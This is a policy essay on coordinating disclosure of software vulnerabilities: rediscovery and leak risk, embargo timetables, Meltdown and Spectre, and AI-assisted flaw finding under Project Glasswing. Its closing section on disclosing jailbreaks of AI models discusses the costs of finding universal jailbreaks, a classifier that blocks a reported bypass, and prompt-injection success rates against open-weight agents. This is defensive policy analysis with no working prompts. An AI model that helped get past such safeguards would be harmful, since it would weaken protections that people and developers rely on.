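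Microsoft acted on the suspicion anyway. In July 2025 it restricted members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", a spokesman said in *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025). These members now receive only general written descriptions instead of proof-of-concept code, according to *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025).

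The new rule depends on the law a company is under, so Microsoft didn't have to prove that anyone had misbehaved. An honest firm in a country with a reporting duty like China's may have to choose between honoring its contract and obeying its government. The holder should therefore count both its recipients and the bodies they must inform. Five companies that must each tell two agencies count as fifteen recipients. Under the restriction, engineers who get only a description will also need longer to build and test a detection rule, and their customers will be exposed in the meantime.

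### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 still supply most of the figures on rediscovery, and they asked different questions.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, studied more than 200 exploits that a private research group had built between 2002 and 2016. They considered the collection fairly typical of what a sophisticated state might hold. For each year, they calculated the share of the stock that outsiders had found and disclosed by the end of the year, then removed those exploits before the next count. The median share was 5.76 percent for one-year periods and 0.87 percent for 90-day periods. Over the full 14 years, the share was about 40 percent.

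The widely quoted 5.76 percent is an optimistic assumption for a holder, because the same RAND data also support a higher figure. Using a model with a constant rate of discovery, Ablon and Bogart estimated that the 127 exploits with known dates had an average life of 6.9 years before an outsider detected the flaw. That rate implies a yearly chance of detection of 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or 13.5 percent. The lower figure is a median over widely varying years, and it comes from a stock that included exploits of uncertain status.

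Exploits that the group had bought from outside sellers lasted only 1.4 years on average. This is the closest public evidence on how much an extra party shortens an exploit's life, since a seller also knows the flaw and may have sold it to others. Sellers may also have offered flaws that were easier to find, so the extra party may not explain the whole difference.

The main objection to the RAND figures, raised by Jason Healey of Columbia University and reported by The Intercept (2017), is that RAND measured how often its private stock overlapped with flaws that became public, whereas critics of stockpiling worry about overlap with the secret stocks of other states and criminals. Ablon and Bogart acknowledge the gap but suggest that a small overlap with public flaws may mean a small overlap with other secret stocks. That doesn't follow, because two intelligence services that want the same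 kinds of access and use similar methods could easily hold more flaws in common with each other than with researchers working for rewards.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used vendors' records instead. They collected more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, an encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two separate parties had reported it. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7 percent, with 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. In OpenSSL, 2 of 57 flaws were rediscovered. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

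These figures come from the revised edition of October 2017. Herr and colleagues had found that some duplicates in the first edition came from Google's automated testing or from one person reporting twice, and removing them lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points. They also removed a thought experiment about the NSA's stock of secret flaws, which had suggested that rediscovery of those flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. People still quote that estimate, although Herr and colleagues have withdrawn it.

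The two studies' results differ largely because they covered different flaws and finders. Professionals had selected RAND's exploits for operations, and the outsiders often searched in other ways. In *Taking Stock*, both finders reported to the same vendor and often used the same tools. They were not always independent, because researchers watch where others succeed and look there too. That raises the measured rate. But the count also stops when the patch becomes public and omits finders who tell nobody, which lowers the rate.

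RAND's figure, adjusted upwards, is probably the more useful one for a government, but the length of time matters more than the choice of study. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) points out that over longer periods it is harder to argue that the two sides look for different flaws, since RAND's own rate climbs from under 1 percent in 90 days to about 40 percent over 14 years. The Shadow Brokers' files also gave the public a small glimpse of a real state stockpile. Herr and colleagues note that of five serious vulnerabilities in those files, one had already been found in use and patched by the vendor. Five flaws are far too few to support a rate.

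### What AI tools change

Both studies describe searches by people and by older testing software. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoK* that coordinated disclosure also assumes that discovery is scarce, so that a flaw is unlikely to be found again before the vendor fixes it. Their preprint reviews the evidence on AI in vulnerability research and concludes that AI agents could find, confirm and patch real flaws without human help by October 2025, and that models anyone can download matched them at finding and confirming flaws within months. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. Reports of severe flaws that had survived for ten years or more in widely used code rose several-fold.

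More direct evidence comes from tests of whether different models find the same flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten models, none of them the most advanced, could find 95 real vulnerabilities that AI systems had discovered earlier. The best model found 65 in four attempts. All the models together found 84 when they had extra context about the code. Three inexpensive models found 70 in twelve combined attempts, for a total of $66.

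Windows is a harder test because researchers outside Microsoft can't read its source code. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven models searched the core of the operating system and submitted 334 reports. Reviewers accepted 248 of them as real flaws, counting each flaw once for each model that found it. The most successful model found 116, and the three models that anyone can download found 13 to 19 each. The lowest cost was about $11 per flaw.

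Results also vary from run to run. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran each of its models twice over the same software and divided the number of flaws found in both runs by the number found in either. The ratio ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, so a model can miss a flaw in one run that it finds in another. This should give a holder little reassurance, because an attacker can run the model again.

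None of these tests gives a yearly rate for secret government flaws. *HoF-Bench* used flaws that AI had already found, so they are easier for AI to find than a random sample would be. Outside a test, someone must also decide to search the affected product. The flaws that stay in an intelligence service's stock may also be the ones that AI tools tend to miss.

AI has probably raised the rate more for some kinds of vulnerability than for others. Mosk classifies 17.3 percent of the vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and September 2026 as the kind that AI systems most often find, such as memory errors that a test program can trigger. For the firms with early access to Anthropic's model, the share was 36.3 percent. A memory error in popular open-source code is now hard to keep secret, while a design mistake in an obscure industrial controller may still remain secret for years.

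Before deciding to withhold a flaw, or to keep withholding it, a holder can run several cheap, downloadable models over the product to see whether any of them finds it. The holder can do this on its own machines, whereas using a company's online service would add a recipient. If a run costing $66 finds the flaw, the holder should assume that other people have it or soon will.

### The chance that a secret gets out

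Suppose each of n holders, including the original one, has the same yearly chance p of leaking a flaw, and leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If r is the chance that an outsider independently finds the flaw, the chance of a leak or an outside discovery is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p)ⁿ.

The table uses p = 1 percent only as an illustration, since nobody has measured how often governments leak each other's flaws. Five holders might be a small circle of close allies, and 32 is the number of NATO members.

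| Yearly chance of rediscovery (r) | 1 holder | 5 holders | 32 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 4.9% | 27.5% |
| 5.7% (RAND's median year) | 6.6% | 10.3% | 31.6% |
| 13.5% (from RAND's average life) | 14.4% | 17.7% | 37.3% |
| 50% (a guess for a flaw AI finds easily) | 50.5% | 52.5% | 63.8% |

When few parties know of a flaw, rediscovery can contribute more risk than leaks. At RAND's lower rate, a holder that shares with four allies raises its risk from 6.6 to 10.3 percent, and more than half of the 10.3 percent would remain if nobody ever leaked. With 32 holders, leaks account for most of the risk. When the flaw is easy to find, sharing with four allies adds only about two percentage points (bottom row), because the secret was unlikely to last anyway. If AI does raise the rediscovery rate, each extra recipient will add less risk.

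Recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak. If four recipients each have a 0.5 percent chance of leaking and a fifth has a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one leak is 11.8 percent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the fifth recipient, so improving the weakest recipient's security or leaving it out reduces risk more than removing recipients at random.

The assumption of independence fails in several ways, and they don't all push in the same direction:

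- Several allies may use the same contractor or network, so one intruder reaches them all. For a single flaw, this makes the formula too pessimistic. If all 32 holders shared one system and could leak only through it, the chance would be 1 percent rather than 27.5 percent.
- People may take less care of a secret that many others hold, since investigators are less likely to trace a leak to them. Then p rises with n, and the formula is too optimistic.
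- Leaks can cause rediscovery. A rumour that someone has found a flaw in a product draws other researchers to it.
- A recipient may pass the information on, lawfully or not, and the true n is then larger than the holder's list.

### One store or a hundred separate releases

The same total risk can be concentrated in one event or spread across many. A central store of 100 flaws might have a 2 percent chance each year of a breach that exposes them all, while 100 separate releases might each have an independent 2 percent chance of leaking.

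| | One store | 100 separate releases |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of flaws lost | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of losing at least one | 2% | 86.7% |
| Chance of losing ten or more | 2% | about 1 in 30,000 |
| Chance of losing all 100 | 2% | effectively zero |

The harm from a leak probably grows faster than the number of flaws in it, which favours separate releases even when the expected number of leaked flaws is the same. Vendors can rush out two emergency patches in a week, and most companies can install them. A hundred at once would overwhelm vendors and companies, and attackers could pick whichever flaws the defenders hadn't reached.

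Separate releases lead to a loss in most years, which the averages don't show. Each loss may start a quarrel over who was responsible and make the next release harder to approve. The releases may also not stay separate. If one ministry keeps all 100 files on the same mail server, it has created a single store without planning or protecting it as one.

Splitting the store into four compartments of 25 flaws each, on separate networks and under different administrators, makes a total loss much less likely. The expected loss stays at 2 flaws and the chance of at least one breach rises from 2 percent to 7.8 percent, but the chance of losing all 100 flaws falls to about 1 in 6 million. That last figure assumes the compartments are independent, which would be false if one administrator's password opened all four.

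Setting both chances at 2 percent is another assumption. A store attracts more capable attackers than a single file, though it can also be better protected. Anyone proposing a store should have to argue that its yearly chance of a total breach is lower than the chance that an ordinary release leaks. If the chances are equal, average losses are the same, but the store's losses in a bad year are much larger.

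### When sharing is worth it

Withholding a flaw from an ally has a cost whenever attackers get it some other way. Let D be the ally's loss if attackers strike without warning, and s the share of that loss that a warning would prevent. Let H be the harm a leak would cause to everyone, including the intelligence the holder would lose. Sharing with that ally is then worthwhile, roughly, when

r × s × D > p × (1 − r) × H.

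The left side is the loss the warning prevents, and the right side is the harm the new recipient adds. The right side includes 1 − r because a leak does no further damage if attackers already know about the flaw.

Suppose a warning prevents 60 percent of the loss and p is 1 percent. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent, sharing is worthwhile unless a leak would cause more than 3.6 times the ally's own loss. That limit rises to 9.4 times at a rate of 13.5 percent and 60 times at 50 percent. People in thirty countries use the router in the earlier example, so a leak could well cause more than 3.6 times the loss that one country faces. At the lowest rediscovery rate, the holder would therefore have a reason to keep the technical detail from a distant ally.

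It could still send only protective advice, which can be the better choice even though it protects less. If an instruction to switch off remote management prevents 40 percent of the loss and has only a 0.2 percent chance of revealing the flaw, the limit at the lowest rate rises from 3.6 times to 12 times.

The formula also ranks recipients by s × D ÷ p, the loss a recipient could prevent relative to its risk of leaking. This ranking doesn't always put the closest allies first. An old ally gains nothing from the details if it doesn't run the product or has no staff to act on them. A less familiar government with thousands of exposed routers and a competent cyber agency may deserve to be told first.

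Once attackers have the flaw, r is close to 1, and telling another recipient adds almost no risk. The NSA was in roughly that position in early 2017, after it learned of the theft. Keeping the flaw secret from its allies could no longer protect the exploit for long, and every week of warning would have given those allies more time to prepare.

The decision still requires judgment, because H is hard to estimate and s is mostly guesswork. There is some evidence that wider knowledge has not yet helped attackers as much as people feared. Lbath and colleagues found that the time from disclosure to attack had not shifted noticeably, despite the surge of disclosures in 2026. But they measured public flaws, which usually had a fix available, and a leaked flaw without a patch is more dangerous.

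### Controls that limit leaks

Holders can lower p by sharing less information, marking each copy, logging access and expelling recipients that break the rules. Evidence on how well these controls work comes mostly from individual cases, because the parties rarely disclose leaks and never learn about some of them.

Microsoft recently reduced what it shares by replacing code with written descriptions, which mainly slows attackers down. In RAND's data, skilled developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit, and almost a third of exploits took a week or less. Historically, defenders would have had some time to respond to a leaked description, but none if code leaked. AI developers now warn that exploits could follow fixes within hours, so that time may already be much shorter.

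Even saying that a flaw exists may not always be safe. Experienced developers told Ablon and Bogart that a hint of a flaw in a particular library is all they need to find it. A holder that wants to warn operators without pointing to the flaw can recommend a broader precaution than the flaw requires, such as switching off all remote access instead of one function. This will inconvenience more people, and some will ignore the advice.

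The holder can mark copies by varying the wording or a harmless detail for each recipient, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. Five places in the text with two versions each can distinguish 32 copies (2⁵). In the 2012 leak, the attack code contained a Microsoft case reference, an accidental mark that pointed investigators towards the company's own distribution. Marking fails if two recipients compare copies and remove the differences, or if someone rewrites the text. It also can't identify a recipient that uses the flaw but publishes nothing, as an intelligence service would.

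Access logs record who opened a file and when, but not what a reader remembered or photographed. They can reveal an analyst who downloads 60 files on a Sunday, and they shorten the list of suspects after a leak. An operator can also add decoy entries that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so that any access raises an alarm. Decoys work best against an intruder who copies everything and less well against an insider who knows which entries are real. In both cases, the alarm comes after the person already has access, and its value depends on how fast the holder can then tell vendors about the genuine entries.

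Expulsion stops future leaks from one recipient but can't take back what that recipient already knows. Microsoft expelled a member of its vulnerability-sharing programme in 2012 and was investigating the same programme again in 2025. The expulsion may have deterred other members in between, but nobody can observe leaks that didn't happen. The threat of expulsion should deter a company whose customers depend on early warnings, provided the company thinks it would be caught. It will do little to deter a company whose government orders it to hand over the information, because that company may fear its government more than losing access. Sharing less information with such companies is more reliable than threatening to expel them.

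## Who is told first, and how long the embargo lasts

When forty manufacturers build the same faulty component into their products, whoever holds the information about the flaw has to tell all of them, because each has to ship its own fix. The holder can still decide in what order to tell them and how long they have to keep the flaw secret.

### Notifying many vendors

FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) covers flaws of this kind. It distinguishes upstream vendors, which supply a component, from downstream vendors, which build it into their products, and from peer vendors, which make rival versions of the same technology. Put in order, and with governments added, its advice gives this sequence:

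1. Confirm the flaw. The finder supplies enough documentation for someone else to reproduce it, since a false alarm wastes time at forty companies.
2. Identify everyone who can fix it. A finder usually can't see which products contain an open-source library, so this step often needs a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
3. Notify them together, because one vendor's fix can reveal the same flaw in another vendor's product.
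4. Add operators and governments once there is something they can do.
5. Agree on a publication date, and tell everyone who joins later what it is.
6. Publish the fixes and the notices at the same time.
7. Prepare for an early leak from the first day, with a notice ready to send.

If the affected products all share one upstream component, its maintainers should hear first, because the other vendors can do little until they have a fix to build in. If the flaw lies in a protocol that each vendor has implemented separately, there is no upstream maintainer, and all the vendors should hear at the same time. FIRST gives an example of what happens when they don't. In 1999 one program included a defence against a weakness in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. Many rival programs lacked that defence until 2008, when someone demonstrated a practical exploit.

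A short public warning before the fix can also help. On 28 April 2016 the developers of OpenSSL announced that they would release fixes for several serious flaws on 3 May, which gave users five days to find their affected machines and schedule staff. Such a warning can name the product, the worst-case impact and where details will appear, but it should leave out the type of flaw and any changes to the code.

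FIRST recommends a "reasonable embargo period" only where there is no clear evidence that the flaw is already public or being exploited. If the flaw becomes known early, the vendor should find out how much has leaked, publish any protective steps it has, and make the fix its top priority.

### The Linux distributors' two-week limit

The makers of Linux distributions, which are complete operating systems built around the Linux kernel, receive advance notice of flaws through private mailing lists run by the security project Openwall. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum embargo of 14 days, with fewer than 7 preferred. The limit was still in effect in April 2026.

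Two weeks is workable because most of the repair happens beforehand. Someone who finds a kernel flaw must first go to the kernel's own security team, wait for the fix, and then tell the distributors, who need time to package and test it. According to a 2023 change to the kernel's documentation on Patchew, the kernel team counts its occasional embargoes from the day a fix exists, while the distributors count theirs from the first message to their list, whether or not there is a fix. If the finder writes to the list too soon, the embargo can therefore end before the flaw is fixed.

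The list also restricts how members use the information more strictly than most government schemes do. Members may use it only to fix the flaw for their users or, in rare, extreme cases, to protect the systems on which those users' security depends. They may not pass it to the rest of their company or to customers, even as an unexplained fix. A member that leaks must urgently tell the reporter and the list, investigate, and report how far the information went. To join, a distribution needs at least a year's public record of fixing flaws within ten days of publication, because a slow vendor's users gain nothing from its early notice.

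Solar Designer (2023), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, conceded that the 14-day limit might be too short for many processor flaws, which also affect proprietary systems whose makers expect far longer embargoes. Almost none of the processor flaws handled since mid-2017 had been brought to the lists, and none with more than 14 days of embargo left, which he attributed to luck.

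### Meltdown and Spectre

The best-known processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, let a program read memory it shouldn't be able to access, such as another customer's passwords on a shared cloud server. Jann Horn of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, began reporting them to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Academic researchers later found Meltdown independently. The chip makers couldn't fix the problem alone because operating systems and cloud services also had to change. The companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, which set the embargo at 222 days, compared with Project Zero's usual limit of 90.

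Before the public announcement, Intel told a limited group of customers about the flaws, among them Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. It did not tell the US government. Smaller cloud providers and the developers of the OpenBSD operating system heard nothing in advance. CERT/CC learned of the flaws when the public did. Its first notice advised people to replace their processors, but it soon changed the advice to installing updates.

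The embargo broke because Linux developers work in public. In late 2017 they rushed through a large change to how the kernel separates its memory from that of ordinary programs, with little explanation of the hurry. An AMD engineer's comment in late December gave another clue. The Register, a technology news site, published the outline of the Intel problem on 2 January, and the companies released the details the next day, six days early.

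On 28 January The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese firms had known of the flaws before the American government did, which raised fears that Beijing could have learned of them and used them. No public evidence suggests that it did. Intel replied that it had planned to tell more parties, including the American government, but that the news broke first. It later told Congress that it had seen no sign of attacks and had shared the information only with companies that could help protect users.

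Intel's reply explains why it told Lenovo before the Department of Homeland Security, since Lenovo had computers to fix and the department could not repair a processor. The reply is less convincing about why Intel waited so long to tell the government. Six days before the seven-month embargo was due to end, Intel still hadn't told the government, which ran many affected machines and would have had almost no time to prepare.

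But telling the US government in June would also have been risky. Because the vendors already knew of the flaws, the equities process would not have applied, and intelligence agencies could have exploited the flaws for months. Other governments would also have asked why they were not told. Giving defensive agencies in several countries a week or two of notice, with a written ban on offensive use, would have addressed most of the complaint with much less risk. Choosing which companies to tell is harder today because a 2021 Chinese rule requires companies to report flaws to the government within two days.

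### Early access to a tool that finds flaws

A holder can also stage access to tools for finding flaws. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations, but not the public, access to its model Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. The twelve launch partners, all based in the United States, included Anthropic itself, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Several had already used the model for some weeks. More than 40 other, unnamed organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined.

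Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries were joining the project, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. It did not name them, but said each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The day before, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported, citing unnamed sources, that ENISA would join. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA had received access. Neither report makes clear what the two bodies may do with the model, or whether they may pass its findings to member states.

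OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Mosk notes that the company's public models restrict high-risk cyber uses and that vetted security professionals can get less restricted versions.

This kind of head start ends when someone else builds an equally good tool, and the holder doesn't control when that happens. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the partners had to find the flaws and get the fixes installed in that time.

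### Reporting what the model finds

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report dated 22 May, describes how the company handled flaws in open-source software. Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces each finding, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists, and then writes to the maintainers. By that date, reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the findings that the model rated high or critical, and 90.6 percent were genuine. Some maintainers asked for unchecked reports, and others asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

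The software industry's convention is to publish a flaw 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Anthropic said in May that its own policy follows this convention. The policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, covers flaws the company finds in open-source software and, with authorisation, in closed-source software. A shorter limit would make sense if other people's models will soon find the same flaws. But volunteer maintainers who can't patch a flaw within 90 days won't meet a shorter deadline, and publishing the flaw without a patch helps attackers.

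The backlog grew over the summer. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the company's public count for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gave new figures for 2 November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, while the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled. Some of these are not real flaws, because 3,225 of the November reports went to maintainers without outside review. But the model had produced 37,966 candidate findings, most of which had not reached a maintainer. Anthropic's store of unpatched flaws is now worth stealing and carries the same risks as a government's.

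Delay has already made some reports redundant. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the company's published ledger about five months into the project and found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. He also found that the model had rated 91.5 percent of a set of flaws high or critical, while maintainers agreed on only 51.3 percent. The ledger listed 202 fixed findings when the dashboard showed 421. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability information, but anyone can repeat the comparison. In June VulnCheck had also objected that some findings had passed the 90-day limit without being published. Withholding an unpatched flaw may well be right, but people soon stop hurrying to meet a deadline if nothing happens when it passes.

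Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that the company asked the public to trust it without details. The ledger addresses part of this complaint by listing a hash of each finding's full description, which outsiders can check against the details when Anthropic publishes them. A full report is much harder to guess than a short index entry, so the hash reveals little. It proves that Anthropic had written the report by a certain date, but not that the flaw is real.

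### The November 2026 study

Mosk's working paper is the most careful test so far of whether early access helped. He combined the worldwide CVE catalogue with China's national database to get 177,104 vulnerabilities published from January 2024 to October 2026. He compared 13 firms that had access (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. The main comparison runs from October 2025 to September 2026 and measures how much more disclosures rose at the firms with access than at the Chinese firms.

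He measured a firm's N disclosures in a month as log(1 + N), so that a rise from 5 to 10 counts about as much as one from 50 to 100. The estimated effect was 0.784, which means that disclosures rose by a factor of about 2.2 (e^0.784), or about 36 extra disclosures per firm each month. When he tested a false launch date one year earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should.

The estimated rise was only about 40 percent when compared with 26 large firms outside China, and it was statistically weaker. Timing may explain most of the gap between this estimate and the one based on Chinese firms. The comparison with firms outside China stops in May 2026, before some of them could have joined. The effect relative to Chinese firms was also small at first, roughly 27 percent in the month of access and 68 percent in the next, and grew later. The 40 percent figure is the safer estimate for the first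 two months, and nobody has a comparison with similar Western firms for the rest of the year.

The number of published flaws found by the firms' own teams rose from about 4 a month to 32. Outside researchers who had worked only on these firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code. Part of the fall may continue an earlier trend. The median time between a vendor reserving a catalogue number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. This could reflect a shorter embargo, but it could also be because vendors that find their own flaws reserve the number only when the fix is ready.

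The evidence on attacks is weaker. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers were using fell mainly because the firms disclosed many more flaws that no attacker was using. The number of attacked flaws did not change, which is consistent with a moderate underlying rise or fall but not with a doubling.

Anthropic chose the firms that got access, so they may have been about to improve anyway. Before the launch, the 27 Chinese firms that Mosk identified by name disclosed about five flaws a month, compared with 29 at a firm with access, and Chinese law governs how the Chinese firms publish. His finding that repairs did not slow covers only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed. The data exclude Anthropic's undisclosed backlog and don't show whether customers installed the patches.

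### Who gets left out

European officials and banks worried for weeks that select American and British organisations had a tool they lacked, according to CPO Magazine. Financial regulators complained that confidentiality agreements kept findings inside the partner group, to which most supervisors did not belong. Anthropic said that partners had initially asked for the agreements and that it later adapted them, according to Tech Brew. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports both the change and the Pentagon's use of the model to find and patch flaws across the US government.

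Anthropic says it started with large firms because their code is so widely used. It estimates that, for most of the organisations that joined in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so a single repair protects people who never use the model. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need such tools, and it opened access beyond the first group after 56 days. Outside researchers have moved to other code, which spreads the benefit a little further.

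This works well for Windows or a popular browser, but it does not help a national tax system or a hospital database that only its owner can search for flaws. Organisations outside the programme must also install all the new patches without advance notice, and one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many as usual. The American order to suspend two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, showed that a foreign partner's access depends on the US government as well as on Anthropic.

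Publishing the admission rule, the names of public bodies with access, and a target date for each later group would address much of the complaint. Besides holding accounts themselves, ENISA and national cyber agencies could nominate the domestic vendors whose failure would do the most harm.

### A model timetable

The risk of a leak rises roughly in proportion to the number of parties under embargo multiplied by the embargo's length. If 60 parties each have a 1 percent yearly chance of leaking, spread evenly over the year, the chance of at least one leak is about 31 percent when all of them know for 222 days and about 2 percent when they know only for the last 14 days. An outsider may also find the flaw independently during the embargo. At the rate implied by RAND's average exploit life, the chance of this within 90 days is 3.5 percent. For a flaw with even odds of rediscovery in a year,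 it is nearly 16 percent.

Only the few who write the fix should therefore be under a long embargo. The timetable below is for a flaw in an open-source component that many manufacturers use. The days it lists are a starting point for negotiation.

| Day | Who joins | What they receive | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The component's maintainers and one lead coordinator | Technical detail and a proof of concept | Reproduce the flaw, begin the fix and draft an emergency notice |
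| 7 | Manufacturers whose engineers must help design the fix | Technical detail | Confirm which products are affected |
| 30 | All other affected manufacturers and distributors, at the same hour | The tested fix | Package and test it |
| 35 | Defensive cyber agencies in the countries most exposed | Product, impact and protective steps; no offensive use | Prepare advice for infrastructure operators |
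| 39 | The public | Notice that a fix is coming, with no hint of the flaw's type | Find affected machines and schedule staff |
| 44 | The public | The fix and a description | Install it |
| Up to 74 | The public | Exploit code, if publication serves defenders | Test their protection |

If the maintainers have no fix on day 30, the coordinator can extend the writing stage once, for a stated reason, and delay the later stages by the same number of days. The writing stage may take months for a processor flaw, but the last 14 days need not be extended. If attackers start using the flaw or the details leak, the coordinator sends the emergency notice that day to everyone in the table. A named person, or their deputy, should have the authority to send it at the weekend.

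### Signs that an embargo is too long or too wide

An embargo has usually run too long when one of these things happens:

- a second finder reports the same flaw independently;
- the fix is finished and tested, but the publication date is still weeks away;
- the fix appears in a public code repository, where anyone can study it;
- a vendor asks for a second extension and gives the same reason as for the first;
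- large members have protected their own services while their customers wait.

Coordinators find it harder to notice when too many parties have been told, because each was probably added for a decent reason. Openwall asks anyone about to post to its lists what reasonable action the members could take before publication, and a coordinator can ask the same about each recipient. Recipients who have done nothing after a week probably didn't need the details yet. A coordinator has already lost control of the information if they can't list everyone who has it, or if they hear about new recipients from someone other than the party that told them. Journalists asking about the right component by name is a late sign of a leak, and by then the emergency notice should be ready to go out within hours.

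## How jailbreaks differ from software flaws, and how to grade them

An embargo on a software flaw normally ends with a patch. The developer of a jailbroken model may never have a complete fix, but it can often block the known technique for all its customers on the same day. Whoever holds a jailbreak therefore has to plan its disclosure without the patch date that most disclosure schedules are based on.

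### What counts as a fix

A software patch usually removes the faulty code. The first patch can be incomplete, as Microsoft's was for SharePoint, but engineers know what a complete fix would look like. AI developers have no equivalent fix for jailbreaks. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that making any model fully resistant to them is "probably impossible". MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested 39 models, and none kept its ordinary safety rating under jailbreak attack. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the American standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt.

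The proof rules out perfect safeguards, but a developer can still make the next jailbreak expensive to find. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models and published the costs in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Finding a jailbreak that worked on most harmful requests in a field cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so finding one for either model would cost more than $14,200. FAR.AI used a basic set of publicly documented attacks, so those two models may still fail against better ones. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

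Blocking a jailbreak can also make the model worse for honest users. After Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to check what users ask and what the model answers. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes an argument that no clean fix existed, because the prompts were defensive requests and a model that refuses them becomes worse at fixing bugs. This argument is persuasive for finding flaws in code, which defenders do every day, but much less so for ransomware, which few defenders need a model to write.

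Developers disagree about whether a fix covers one jailbreak or a whole class of them. Google has argued that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class after seeing a few examples. FAR.AI's results give them some support, since two developers' models already withstand documented attacks that still work on the other two. But the 99 percent figure for Fable 5 covers a single technique and doesn't show how the classifier handles related ones. A developer that reports a fix should therefore state whether it tested the original prompt, reworded versions, or different methods with the same aim.

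### Hosted models and models anyone can download

Unlike a router manufacturer, the developer of a hosted model doesn't have to wait for customers to install a patch. Anthropic had its new classifier ready within 18 days of the American order that suspended Fable 5. Customers couldn't refuse the classifier, even if its false alarms interrupted their work. Customers also reach the model through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a developer may have to check the fix in several places before ending an embargo.

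None of this works for open-weight models. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can run a copy on their own machines. The developer can release a safer version but can't recall the old one. In one respect this is worse than an unpatched router, because the router's owner wants it fixed, while an attacker running their own copy of a model has every reason to keep the version the jailbreak works on.

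Open-weight models also tend to start with weaker protection. The security company Gray Swan tested models as autonomous agents and found the open ones generally easier to manipulate, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. When attackers hid instructions in material the model was reading, Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed within 15 attacks 94.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent for Google's hosted Gemini 4 Argon. These attacks are similar to jailbreaks but not the same, so the figures are only a rough measure of the gap in built-in resistance.

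Someone who finds a jailbreak in an open-weight model should still tell its developer, who can train the next version differently, and the companies that host the model, which can add their own filters. Keeping the technique secret for 90 days while everyone waits for a patch makes little sense, because no patch will reach the copies people have already downloaded, which matter most.

### When one technique works on rival models

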